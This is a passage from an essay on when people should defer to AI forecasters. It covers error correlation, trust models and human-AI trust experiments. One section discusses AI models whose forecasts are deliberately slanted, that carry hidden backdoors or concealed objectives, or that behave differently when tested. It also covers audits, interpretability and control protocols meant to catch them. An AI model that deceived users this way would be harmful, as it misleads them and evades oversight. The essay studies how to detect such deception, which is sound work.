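The best weight is 1/10 if the errors are independent (r = 0) and zero if r is 1/3.

| Weight on her own estimate | Squared error if r = 0 | Squared error if r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pure deference) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 100% (ignoring the AI) | 9.00 | 9.00 |

If the donor's errors and the AI's are independent, the total evidence view is right in principle. The philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues that combining an authority's reason with one's own can do at least as well as preemption at reaching the truth, and here it does slightly better. But combining the two estimates can reduce the donor's squared error by at most 10%. If she gives her own estimate more than 20% of the weight, she does worse than if she had ignored it, and if she weights the two estimates equally, her squared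 error is two and a half times as large as with pure deference. Huemer's worry that weighing both views offers little benefit and a lot of risk seems justified. To do better than deferring, she would have to know roughly how accurate she and the AI are on a question neither has answered before, and avoid overestimating her own accuracy.

The correlation would be 1/3 if the donor had read only a few of the articles that the AI read, and the AI had made good use of them all. Her estimate would then differ from the AI's only because she missed or misread things. Her error would be the AI's error plus a further, unrelated error, which makes r equal to a/u. The numerator of the formula becomes a² − a² = 0, so her view deserves no weight, whatever the size of the two errors.

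In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann argue for a limited form of preemption. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, they say, she typically also has reason to think that this belief results from a better evaluation of her own evidence. She should therefore stop relying on that evidence directly. She can still think the evidence has value, as long as she thinks the authority has already taken it into account.

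Most unstudied questions are like this. Because the donor hasn't studied them, she has little information about them that isn't public, and an AI forecaster can read far more of the public information than she can. Her 30% probably came from some headlines about vaccine research and a general feeling about medical progress. The same holds if the question is outside the AI's tested range. If the AI's typical error doubled to 2 years and hers stayed at 3, her estimate would deserve 31% of the weight if it were independent, but still none if it were based on a subset of the AI's information.

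An AI can also be careless with a source that she read properly, which makes their errors less correlated and gives her view back some weight. The weight can even be negative if she tends to make the same mistakes as the AI but exaggerates them. For example, if r were 1/2, the best weight on her estimate would be about −7%. If the AI forecast 2033 and she forecast 2036, the best estimate would then be a couple of months earlier than 2033.

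If a skilled forecaster is as accurate as the AI and their errors are independent, she should give each estimate half the weight. The average then has half the expected squared error of either estimate alone. Even if their errors have a correlation of 1/2, averaging reduces the expected squared error by a quarter. A superforecaster who simply adopted the AI's number would therefore discard useful information.

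Averaging can mislead when the estimates are probabilities, though. Suppose a user and an AI both start at 50% on whether a ceasefire will hold, and each reaches 70% from entirely separate evidence. Each one's evidence favours the ceasefire by 7 to 3, so together the evidence gives odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. If both had read the same reports, the answer would be 70%. Preemption and averaging give 70% in both cases. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), argues that preemption's problems are especially bad when a person and an authority already agree. Separate evidence is one reason this might be so.

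Jennifer Lackey goes further in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, arguing that neither always adding an authority's reasons to one's own nor always replacing one's own with them (preempting) is a good general policy. She concludes that nobody should ever believe preemptively. The formula supports her premise, since the right weight for one's own view depends on the errors in both views and how they correlate. But her conclusion makes less difference than it seems to, because when that weight is zero, weighing everything correctly leads to the same forecast as preempting.

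### Knowledge the AI does not have

Suppose an AI forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company's new phone will go on sale by December, but an engineer at the company learned this morning that the phone's battery had failed a safety test. She should not adopt the 80%, even if the AI has a much better record on product launches in general, because she knows something decisive that it could not have found. If her typical error on this question were 1 and the AI's were 3, her estimate would deserve 90% of the weight.

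Lange covers this case under novel evidence and suggests that the user could either weigh her own reasons against the AI's conclusion or ask it for an updated assessment. Asking again is usually better, because once the engineer has told the system about the battery, it again has all the information she has, and she can reasonably adopt the new forecast. This costs a few dollars, and she doesn't have to guess how much one failed test should delay a launch.

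A user can't always tell the AI everything relevant that she knows. She may have a duty to keep a test secret, for example. Some knowledge is hard to put into words, such as a wife's sense that her husband has been unhappy since the spring. The AI's forecast also depends on what the user chooses to tell it. Someone who wants her marriage to last may describe it in a way that yields a comforting forecast, and if she adopted that forecast, she would be indirectly deferring to herself.

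People can easily mistake a strong feeling for special knowledge. A sensible test is whether they can name a fact that the AI lacks. The engineer can name one, but the donor probably can't, and looking through the sources behind the 7% would help her check.

### Trusting a source without copying its numbers

So far, adopting a forecast has meant believing the same number. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) instead say that a person defers to a source if, for any decision she might face, she would rather use the source's probabilities than her own. She still decides for herself how much the outcomes matter, such as whether halving colds is worth $5 billion or $10 billion.

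They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on her beliefs, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If a person learns only that the source's estimate of a quantity is at least t, her own estimate should be at least t as well. For a yes-or-no event, learning only that the forecast was 70% or more should leave her at least 70% confident that the event will happen, and learning only that it was 70% or less should leave her at most 70% confident.

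This kind of deference is less demanding than matching the source's forecast exactly. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the paper, gives the example of a weather forecaster who only ever says 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. A listener puts the chance of rain at 40%. If he learned that her forecast was at least 75%, he would raise his estimate to 75%. If he learned that it was exactly 75%, he would raise it only to 70%, because he thinks she is slightly overconfident when she says 75%.

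Suppose someone offers him a ticket for 72 cents that pays $1 if it rains. On his own, he wouldn't buy it. Alice would buy it whenever her forecast was 75% or 100%. He expects it to rain 75% of those times, so if he lets her decide, he expects to make an average of 3 cents on each ticket she buys. He would do better if he could hear her forecast first and decline the ticket when she said 75%. He can therefore prefer her probabilities to his original one and still improve on them.

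Dorst and colleagues give another reason not to require a listener to match an expert's opinions exactly. A good expert may be unsure whether her opinions are the ones to follow. A listener who learned that they are would know something she doesn't, so he couldn't consistently match all her opinions, including her doubts about herself. Total Trust avoids this problem because it doesn't require an exact match.

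It is also equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure. Expecting a better Brier score isn't enough, as a bet adapted from one of the paper's counterexamples shows. A user gives an event a 40% chance and expects an AI's forecast to be either 90% or 40%, with equal probability. She thinks the event will happen in 80% of the cases where the forecast is 90%, and in none of the cases where it is 40%. She expects the AI to have the better Brier score, 0.165 against 0.24 for her own forecast. But if she relies on its forecast to decide whether to buy an 85-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, she will buy whenever the forecast is 90%. She expects only 80% of those tickets to win, for an average loss of 5 cents a ticket.

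The user in this example should defer to the system but correct its forecast, treating 90% as 80%. This correction requires evidence about how often the system's forecasts near 90% come true.

The proof covers sources that one trusts on every question, and nobody should trust an AI forecaster that way. For trust limited to certain questions, Dorst and colleagues prove that preferring to make decisions with the source's probabilities implies Total Trust, but they only conjecture the converse. The condition also concerns what a person expects of a source, not whether she is right to expect it, so someone who believes in horoscopes could satisfy it. It describes what deference commits people to, but they still need track records to judge which sources deserve deference.

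### Believing without understanding

A donor who adopts the 7% forecast knows roughly how likely colds are to halve, but she may not know why. She couldn't say whether a successful trial in 2028 should raise the number to 10% or to 40%, or whether the chance would be similar for influenza. She could ask the AI, but she would have to pay for each new question, while someone who understood the subject could answer many herself. Zagzebski, who defends taking moral beliefs on authority, says that moral understanding can't come from testimony, although other people can help someone reach it.

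None of this affects the accuracy of the 7% forecast, because a belief is no less likely to be true when the person holding it can't explain it. Huemer also doubts the objection that deference might give people true beliefs without giving them knowledge. If the experts are reliable, it is unclear why beliefs based on their word shouldn't count as knowledge, and if they aren't, a layperson's own reasoning probably isn't reliable either.

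Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, replies that critical thinking is valuable not only for its reliability but also for forming and using a "critical identity". This is a good reason to think through some questions for oneself, even apart from the risk of losing the skill without practice, but a much weaker reason to believe the conclusions one reaches. The donor can enjoy a month of learning how rhinoviruses evade the immune system, arrive at an estimate of 20%, and still adopt the forecast of 7%.

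She needs some understanding to defer well. Without it, she can't tell whether her question is outside the system's range or whether a fact she knows is missing from its information. If she thinks influenza is just a bad cold, she might not notice that the 7% was about respiratory infections in general.

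## How could outsiders know that a forecaster is honest?

A donor who understands colds can still be misled by an AI forecast if someone has skewed it for their own benefit. Suppose the company behind her AI forecaster also sold a popular cold remedy and wanted donors to think that colds would never be eliminated. It could leave the forecasts about elections and wars alone, so that the system kept its ranking in forecasting tournaments, and lower only the forecasts for projects that threatened its sales. The system would be competent but not honest, where honesty means giving the most accurate probability it can, regardless of who benefits.

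The developer's interest is only one possible source of slant. A government can press developers to tilt certain answers. An outsider can publish false web pages for the system's searches to find, or slip doctored examples into its training data. Training might also give a system aims that nobody intended. The developer may know no more than the user does about an outsider's tampering or these unintended aims.

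Accuracy scores are bad at detecting occasional dishonesty. If an otherwise well-calibrated system shifts its forecast by ten percentage points on one question in a hundred, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.1² / 100 = 0.0001, which is too small for any tournament to measure.

### Goldman's five clues

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she knows too little to judge the subject herself. Socrates had already wondered whether a layman could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman lists five clues the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the opinions of people who assess experts (including the universities that grant degrees), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

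A novice can learn a little from experts' arguments even when she can't check the premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more, though he warns that quick and polished debaters can mislead. This evidence is nearly worthless for AI, because a language model can write a fluent reply to any objection, on whichever side it is told to defend.

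A forecaster's interests remain a good clue to its honesty. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations had unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who funded a report even if she can't follow the science. But a professional witness has an interest in only a few kinds of trial, whereas a large AI company has investors, customers and regulators in almost every field. A user can easily remember to distrust the company's forecasts about its own products, but she is less likely to know when a forecast affects one of its largest customers, such as a seller of nasal sprays.

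Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22nd, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Novices can therefore verify an expert's predictions without becoming experts, and forecasting tournaments do this on a large scale. An AI forecaster can build up a much longer record than any human expert. But the record is evidence of honesty only on the kinds of questions it covers. Systems with excellent records are also the most attractive targets for corruption.

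Expert opinion about experts survives in the form of audits. That leaves agreement, which Goldman treats with the most suspicion. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. In general, if X is one expert's endorsement of a claim H and Y is a second expert's endorsement, then

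odds of H after both = prior odds × [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

If the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether the claim is true or false, the last factor is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. Suppose the first expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the novice initially thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true.

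| The second expert, who also endorses the claim | Novice's new probability |
|---|---|
| copies the first | 80% |
| goes along with the first on 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones | 86% |
| is equally reliable and fully independent | 94% |

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general. One reason to doubt the principle is that people can choose well whom to follow. If a company tested ten AI forecasters, picked one and then copied its answers, the company's forecasts would add nothing on any single question, but the company's choice would be evidence that the system was good.

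### When rival models agree

Carl Shulman's main proposal for making AI trustworthy, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, relies on agreement. Computer scientists from the left and the right would each train a model to predict the world accurately, or train an existing one further. They would then use interpretability techniques, which examine what happens inside a neural network, to find how the model represents what is true, and read its answers from that representation. If people of every party, country and religion followed this procedure and got the same results, even a voter who didn't understand the procedure would have good reason to believe them. Shulman compares this to how scientists of all religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived, although their religions' creation stories conflict.

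Comparing a developer's model with a rival's would probably expose a developer who had slanted its own system, because the rival's model would give different answers. It would not expose anything the models shared, such as a false claim repeated across the web pages they all learned from. If both parties started from the same existing model, both could also inherit whatever its maker had hidden in it.

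So a lot depends on how independent the models are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

That figure exaggerates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faces the same outcome, which pushes the correlation up. If two people independently picked probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions where half of the events happen, their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Spiro's figure is therefore probably not comparable with the correlations in human crowds, which are typically 0.1 to 0.3. The models were also old and had no access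 to news.

More worryingly, all three models in the same experiment overestimated the chance that the answer would be Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Someone who compared their forecasts would have seen broad agreement, even though all three tended to err in the same direction. Spiro also suggests that the models learned their biases from people, because Metaculus forecasters had a similar pattern of errors across subjects before ChatGPT was released. However, this evidence covers only five subjects.

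Some newer models also make similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), who work at Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, compared the forecasts themselves in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. This avoids the problem of the shared outcome. On 113 questions from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among the five models. Excluding Grok from the best combination lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, so each was nearly redundant when the other was present. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and all the models used the same scaffold, which may have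 made their forecasts more alike. Still, someone who checks OpenAI's model against Google's may get almost the same forecast from both.

Research on other tasks has found similar results. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this also holds for forecasting, comparing AI forecasters will become less informative as they improve.

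In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities, which is closer to forecasting. Their errors had correlations of about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values was limited. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters, which is about 1.5 for 15 models and a correlation of 0.65. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models from eight families were equivalent to about three independent ones on questions about images.

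Forecasting models other than language models also share errors. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining 28 COVID-19 forecasting models improved accuracy by 34%. The improvement would have been 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

These results weaken the case for believing something because several AIs agree on it. But they also give more reason to compare AIs' forecasts to catch one dishonest developer, since tampering is easier to see when models otherwise resemble each other. Suppose that two systems' forecasts usually differ by about 5 percentage points, with neither higher on average, and that one developer adds 5 points to every forecast that affects its own business. Comparing the systems would reveal the gap after about ten such questions, without waiting for them to resolve. Checking forecasts near 30% against outcomes would take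 about 500 resolved questions to find the same slant. Comparing two systems wouldn't show which one was slanted, but adding a third might.

### Slant by company and country

Some chatbots have already shown signs of slant. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the war in Gaza. Chinese regulations require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot has declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions publicised mishaps at Google and xAI, but says customers' sensitivity to partisan bias has pushed most developers towards neutrality.

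These cases concern what chatbots say about politics, and a chatbot that avoids a subject could still forecast it accurately. They also don't show that developers from different countries must disagree about the future. Kimi's similarity to GPT-5 and Gemini suggests that they often agree, but few of the questions in that test were likely to embarrass the Chinese government. The questions included whether Discord would announce a stock market listing and whether Greenland would set a date for an independence referendum.

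A proper test would use questions on which somebody has a reason to tilt the answer. Researchers could ask American and Chinese systems for the chance of a banking crisis in each country, or ask every developer's system about lawsuits against its maker and against its rivals. As a related rule of good reasoning, Shulman suggests imagining the same case with the political sides reversed. An AI forecaster that gives a high probability that a scandal will end a Republican's career should give a similar probability for a Democrat in the same position, unless it can point to a relevant difference.

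### Looking inside the model

Shulman's proposal also depends on finding out what a model represents as true, which may differ from what it tells the user. In the simplest version, researchers show the model thousands of statements they know to be true or false and record the numbers the network computes as it reads each one. They then train a small program to tell from those numbers whether a statement is true, and can use it on statements whose truth they don't know.

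The method could reveal when a model gives one answer but represents another as true. But the small program might have learned to recognise something that usually goes with truth, such as what most educated people believe. The two are hard to separate on settled questions, and there are no agreed examples for testing the program on disputed ones, where people most want the answer. Forecasts are harder still, because "colds will halve by 2040" isn't yet true or false, and the model may not contain a more honest probability than the one it gives.

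Inspection has sometimes uncovered a model's hidden aims. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. However, the teams knew they were looking for something wrong, and outsiders rarely get the access that the successful teams had.

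A developer could also build in a hidden backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a special phrase. Shulman said in 2024 that it would be very hard to be sure that a model from another company or country had no backdoors. He compared this to ordinary software. If the CIA had put backdoors in Windows, Russian and Chinese security agencies could search for them, but they couldn't be confident of finding them all.

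Even a perfect inspection of the model would not reveal bias in the scaffold around it. The company with the cold remedy could leave the model unchanged and have the search tool skip articles about successful vaccine trials. The model would then give an honest forecast based on a misleading set of sources.

### Published methods and audits

If developers published everything, including the scaffold, outsiders could look for tricks like this. Rob Wiblin suggested to Shulman that two suspicious governments might both examine a model's training data and retrain it from scratch to confirm that they got the same result. Shulman thought this too optimistic, since people have hidden vulnerabilities in open-source software, which anyone can read. But he agreed that it would help, because every extra record of how a developer built a system is another place where a cheat could slip up.

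Publishing the system would make it risky to slant forecasts crudely, such as by instructing the model to consult its owner's opinions. But it wouldn't prove that the public gets its answers from the same system. An auditor can check this by sending questions from ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers with those from the version she examined. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so her questions should also resemble the ones customers ask.

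The auditors need to be honest as well. Shulman points out that academics and small watchdog groups are independent of the AI companies, though they can't match the companies' resources. On divisive subjects, he wants each faction to have people it trusts among those who train or audit the models. American election supervision has a similar rule, because supervisors from only one party would not convince the other side.

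Auditors will probably use AI for much of the checking, which brings back the problem of shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, using an auditor model from a different family did not reduce the errors it shared with the system it checked. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen made more similar mistakes than two Qwen models of different sizes. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. It also underrates more accurate models, because it can't recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong. An AI auditor might therefore approve a forecast whose slant it shares and reject an honest forecast that is better than its own.

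### Explanations that someone can check

Checking an argument is often easier than finding it. Shulman thinks this could let people use a powerful AI that they don't trust. They would use a weaker model that they do trust to cross-examine the stronger one and require evidence for each step. The goal is a set of rules under which an honest system can make its case but a dishonest one gets caught, even if it is cleverer than its examiner. Researchers would test the rules by training an AI to deceive the examiner while following them. Researchers associated with Redwood Research tried something similar with computer code. They had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors, then tested procedures for getting useful code from it without letting the backdoors through. They made some progress, but the procedures weren't perfect.

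The explanation that came with the 7% forecast cited 212 sources, far more than the donor will read. Another AI could check that every source exists and supports the claim attached to it, and that the arithmetic is right. Inventing even one fact could ruin a dishonest developer's reputation.

Omissions are much harder to catch. Shulman describes how journalists can stir up hatred of a group by reporting one real crime after another by its members, even if the group commits no more crimes than anyone else. An explanation that listed only the failures in fifty years of vaccine research could mislead in the same way, even if every line were true. He suggests testing what readers believe after reading, using questions with known answers, such as official statistics. If people who read the explanation guess that 2% of antiviral trials succeed and the real figure is 10%, it has misled them. As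 an easier check, the donor could ask a rival system for the most important facts that the explanation left out.

The last step, from the facts to the number, is the hardest to check. Nobody can prove that more than 200 viruses and a budget under $500 million imply 7% rather than 12%. Checkable explanations still limit how far a developer can distort a forecast. It would struggle to justify 1% or 60% for colds, but it could lower 12% to 7% without writing anything false.

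### Letting the AIs bet against each other

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander worries that one person's AI might predict that JD Vance would be a great president while another's predicts he would be a bad one. A company might be biased, a government might enforce bias, or AIs from well-meaning developers might absorb different biases from their training data. He proposes settling such disputes in prediction markets, where the AIs would bet against each other. People could then trust the AI that consistently won money from the others, or ignore the individual AIs and use the market price.

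Today's markets have too little money on most questions to attract skilled forecasters. Alexander expects AI to make forecasts so cheap that hundreds of agents could bet on every question, including questions that ordinary people submit. The donor could then post her question about colds and read the price the next day.

Such a market has an advantage over an audit: nobody has to prove that a developer cheated, because a system that gives false probabilities loses money to those that don't. The market also rewards independence. If most of the AIs overestimate the chance of Yes, as Spiro's three models did, an AI without this bias can profit by betting No until the price is right. Comparing or averaging the models offers no such reward, and Alexander's hundreds of agents would be little more useful than a handful if they all ran on similar models.

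The incentive to correct a wrong price is weak when a bet takes years to settle. Suppose the true chance of halving colds by 2040 is zero and the market puts it at 7%. A bot that buys "No" for 93 cents will collect a dollar in fourteen years, a return of about 0.5% a year. A savings account would pay more, so the wrong price could stand for a long time. Markets could help by paying interest on the money in their bets. But they still couldn't settle whether Vance would be a "great" president without a rule for deciding it, and people would argue about the rule instead.

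A company could also bet with an honest system and give the public a slanted one. Its trading profits would then be evidence about a system its customers weren't using. The donor could guard against this by comparing the forecast she received with the market price, if her question had one.

Betting also creates incentives for dishonesty. Alexander notes that traders exploit rules that don't match the apparent meaning of a question, and that some people have threatened journalists to suppress information that would have lost them money. He thinks simply asking an AI has the advantage that the AI isn't after the user's money. A market of AIs would protect people from a biased developer, but it would lose some of this advantage.

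### People who can check nothing

Most people can't do any of these checks themselves, so they have to trust the people who do. Shulman says that voters given a model's source code and hundreds of gigabytes of its internal numbers couldn't make sense of them. He accepts that a bystander without technical skills, faced with rival systems that all claim to be honest, may be "epistemically helpless".

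An outsider choosing between two auditors who disagree about an AI forecaster faces Goldman's problem of how a novice can choose between experts. She would need to know whether the auditors' methods would have found a backdoor or whether their models share training data, and judging that takes nearly as much expertise as doing the audit.

An outsider can ask whether an auditor has ever failed a system. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is honest. If its auditor passes 95% of honest systems and 30% of slanted ones, a pass should raise her confidence to 93%. If the auditor passes every system, her confidence should stay at 80%, because a pass is evidence of honesty only if slanted systems are less likely to get one. Goldman's formula for a second expert works the same way.

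She can also look for checkers who wanted a different result. If a Republican group and a Democratic group both audit the same system and both publish findings that embarrass their own side, she has good reason to believe them even if she doesn't understand their methods. She already relies on strangers this way when she boards a plane or deposits money in a bank, although failures there are much easier to see than failures in forecasting.

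How much checking she should insist on depends on who would gain from misleading her. Few people have a strong motive to bias a forecast about a small charity and the common cold, and two rival systems gave her similar numbers. If she were an official deciding how to regulate AI companies, nearly every developer of a good forecaster would want her to make the same decision. Agreement between their systems would then be very weak evidence that the forecasts were honest, and she would need checkers who don't depend on the industry.

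## Do people give AI advice the weight it deserves?

An honest, accurate forecast does little good if people ignore it, and it can do harm if they follow it when they have better information. The donor has no private information about colds, so she should give the 7% nearly all the weight. The engineer who knows that the phone's battery failed its safety test should give the AI's launch forecast very little weight. In experiments, people adjust their trust well when they quickly learn whether the AI was right. Without that feedback, they tend to respond to poor indicators of accuracy, such as whether the AI shows its reasoning.

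Early studies of automation in aircraft, cars and medicine found dangers both in trusting machines too much and in trusting them too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) then found that people in other settings preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Both findings can be true, because someone who has watched a system fail has a reason for doubt that a newcomer lacks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes aversion as an overreaction, in which a few visible errors lower trust by more than they should. AI forecasters could easily provoke this overreaction, because events that a perfectly calibrated system gives a 7% chance still happen about one time in fourteen,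 and many people will count those forecasts as mistakes.

### A good assistant and an overconfident one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, ran the experiment closest to the donor's situation. They asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an AI assistant throughout. One group's assistant gave advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often such events usually happen. A control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

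Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group, so the overconfident assistant helped about as much as the good one. But one of the six questions had an unusually large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, and they say the result needs more testing.

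People may have gained from the advice without filtering out the bad parts. Each person used only one assistant, so nobody had to tell the two apart, and even following the overconfident assistant uncritically could have helped. Clara, who rounded Ben's 90% forecasts up to 100%, still scored 0.10, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Someone with poor forecasts of her own would gain almost as much from copying Clara as from copying Ben. If the gap between 41% and 29% is real, it suggests that the overconfident assistant's users adopted some of its mistakes.

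The control group's model was also weaker in general, so part of the benefit may have come from better information rather than advice about forecasting. The trial is good evidence that a capable assistant helps ordinary people forecast, but it doesn't show that they can recognise a bad assistant.

### Fifty rounds with instant feedback

People can learn to correct an overconfident AI if they quickly find out when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by working out how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, so guessing would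 score 50%.

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI initially believed 62% of its wrong answers, but by the end they believed only 19%. In the group whose AI had reversed confidence, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

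Li and Steyvers model the learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence c into the accuracy v that a participant attributes to it:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the participant responds to its stated confidence. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 10% as 29%. After each round, both values shift in proportion to how surprising the answer was. Somebody who consults an AI forecaster would also have to learn how much to trust it in general and how strongly to respond to its confidence.

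The donor would find it much harder than the experiment's participants did to learn how much to trust the AI. In the experiment, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have told them apart 97% of the time, and the whole session took about nine minutes. With real forecasts, it takes about 110 resolved questions to notice that events a system gives an 80% chance happen only 70% of the time. A person who asked one such question a month, each about an event a year away, would need ten years. Most experiments on trust in AI use tasks as short as the one in this experiment, whereas the donor won't get any feedback on her question until 2040.

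### Trust borrowed from other tasks

Without feedback on the question at hand, people rely on their experience with the AI on other tasks. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with ten rounds of each. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 percentage points higher that participants estimated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

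The researchers expected rational users to judge an AI afresh on each new task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at grammar is probably better than average at planning trips too. Still, carrying trust from one task to another could mislead people about forecasts. Someone whose chatbot writes excellent emails may trust its view of an election, although ordinary chatbots forecast less accurately than specialised systems.

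Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 70% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had seen it succeed in seven of ten rounds. If it fails in the next round, she should lower her estimate to 64%, which is seven successes in eleven. If she adjusted only half as much, she would lower it to 67%.

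*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and shows that this average combines two very different responses. People reported exactly the same belief after feedback as before 67.3% of the time, but when they did change it, they moved by nearly the full amount. The researchers caution that a person's belief may have changed even when their answer didn't, since they may round 69% up to 70% or be tired of moving the slider. Still, the result doesn't look much like algorithm aversion, because participants mostly reacted too little to what they saw, including the AI's failures.

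### Advice of unknown quality

People often have no experience with the AI advising them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied this situation with 377 Americans, who estimated from photographs of faces the chance that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave the advice "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. With 160 rounds per participant, the study collected 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

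Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, people who are unsure should usually change their estimates the most. Suppose an AI judges whether a person is over 21, and it is right 80% of the time whatever the person's age. If its answer is "Over 21", someone who had put the chance at 50% should move to 80%, while someone who had put it at 5% should move only to 17%, because she already had strong evidence the other way.

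The participants did the reverse. They revised their estimates most when the AI flatly contradicted a confident estimate, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when the AI agreed with a confident estimate. The group given details of the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern as the group given none, so telling people how good a system is may not be enough to make them use it well.

Revising a forecast a lot after an AI contradicts it can be reasonable. A participant who suspects that her 5% was overconfident has good reason to abandon it when the AI disagrees. The small response from unsure people is more worrying, because they resemble the donor, who has no considered view of her own. The donor's task is easier than theirs, though, because she can adopt "7%" as her estimate, while "More likely Under 21" gives only a direction.

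### Reasoning on display

Many AI products now show users some of the model's reasoning. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether this helps people judge when to trust the AI. In the study, 752 people played hiring managers. For the first twenty rounds, participants and the AI saw the same two ratings of each candidate, for education and experience. In the next twenty, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI could not see this rating. Like the engineer, participants then had important information that the AI lacked.

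They used this information, but less when the AI displayed its reasoning. In the later rounds, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when it showed no reasoning, 81.3% when it showed brief reasoning and 81.7% when it showed extensive reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning and by 15.0 in the group that saw extensive reasoning. Part of that difference may come from the second group's higher starting point, since the reasoning had modestly improved people's decisions in the earlier rounds, when it was right to rely on the AI.

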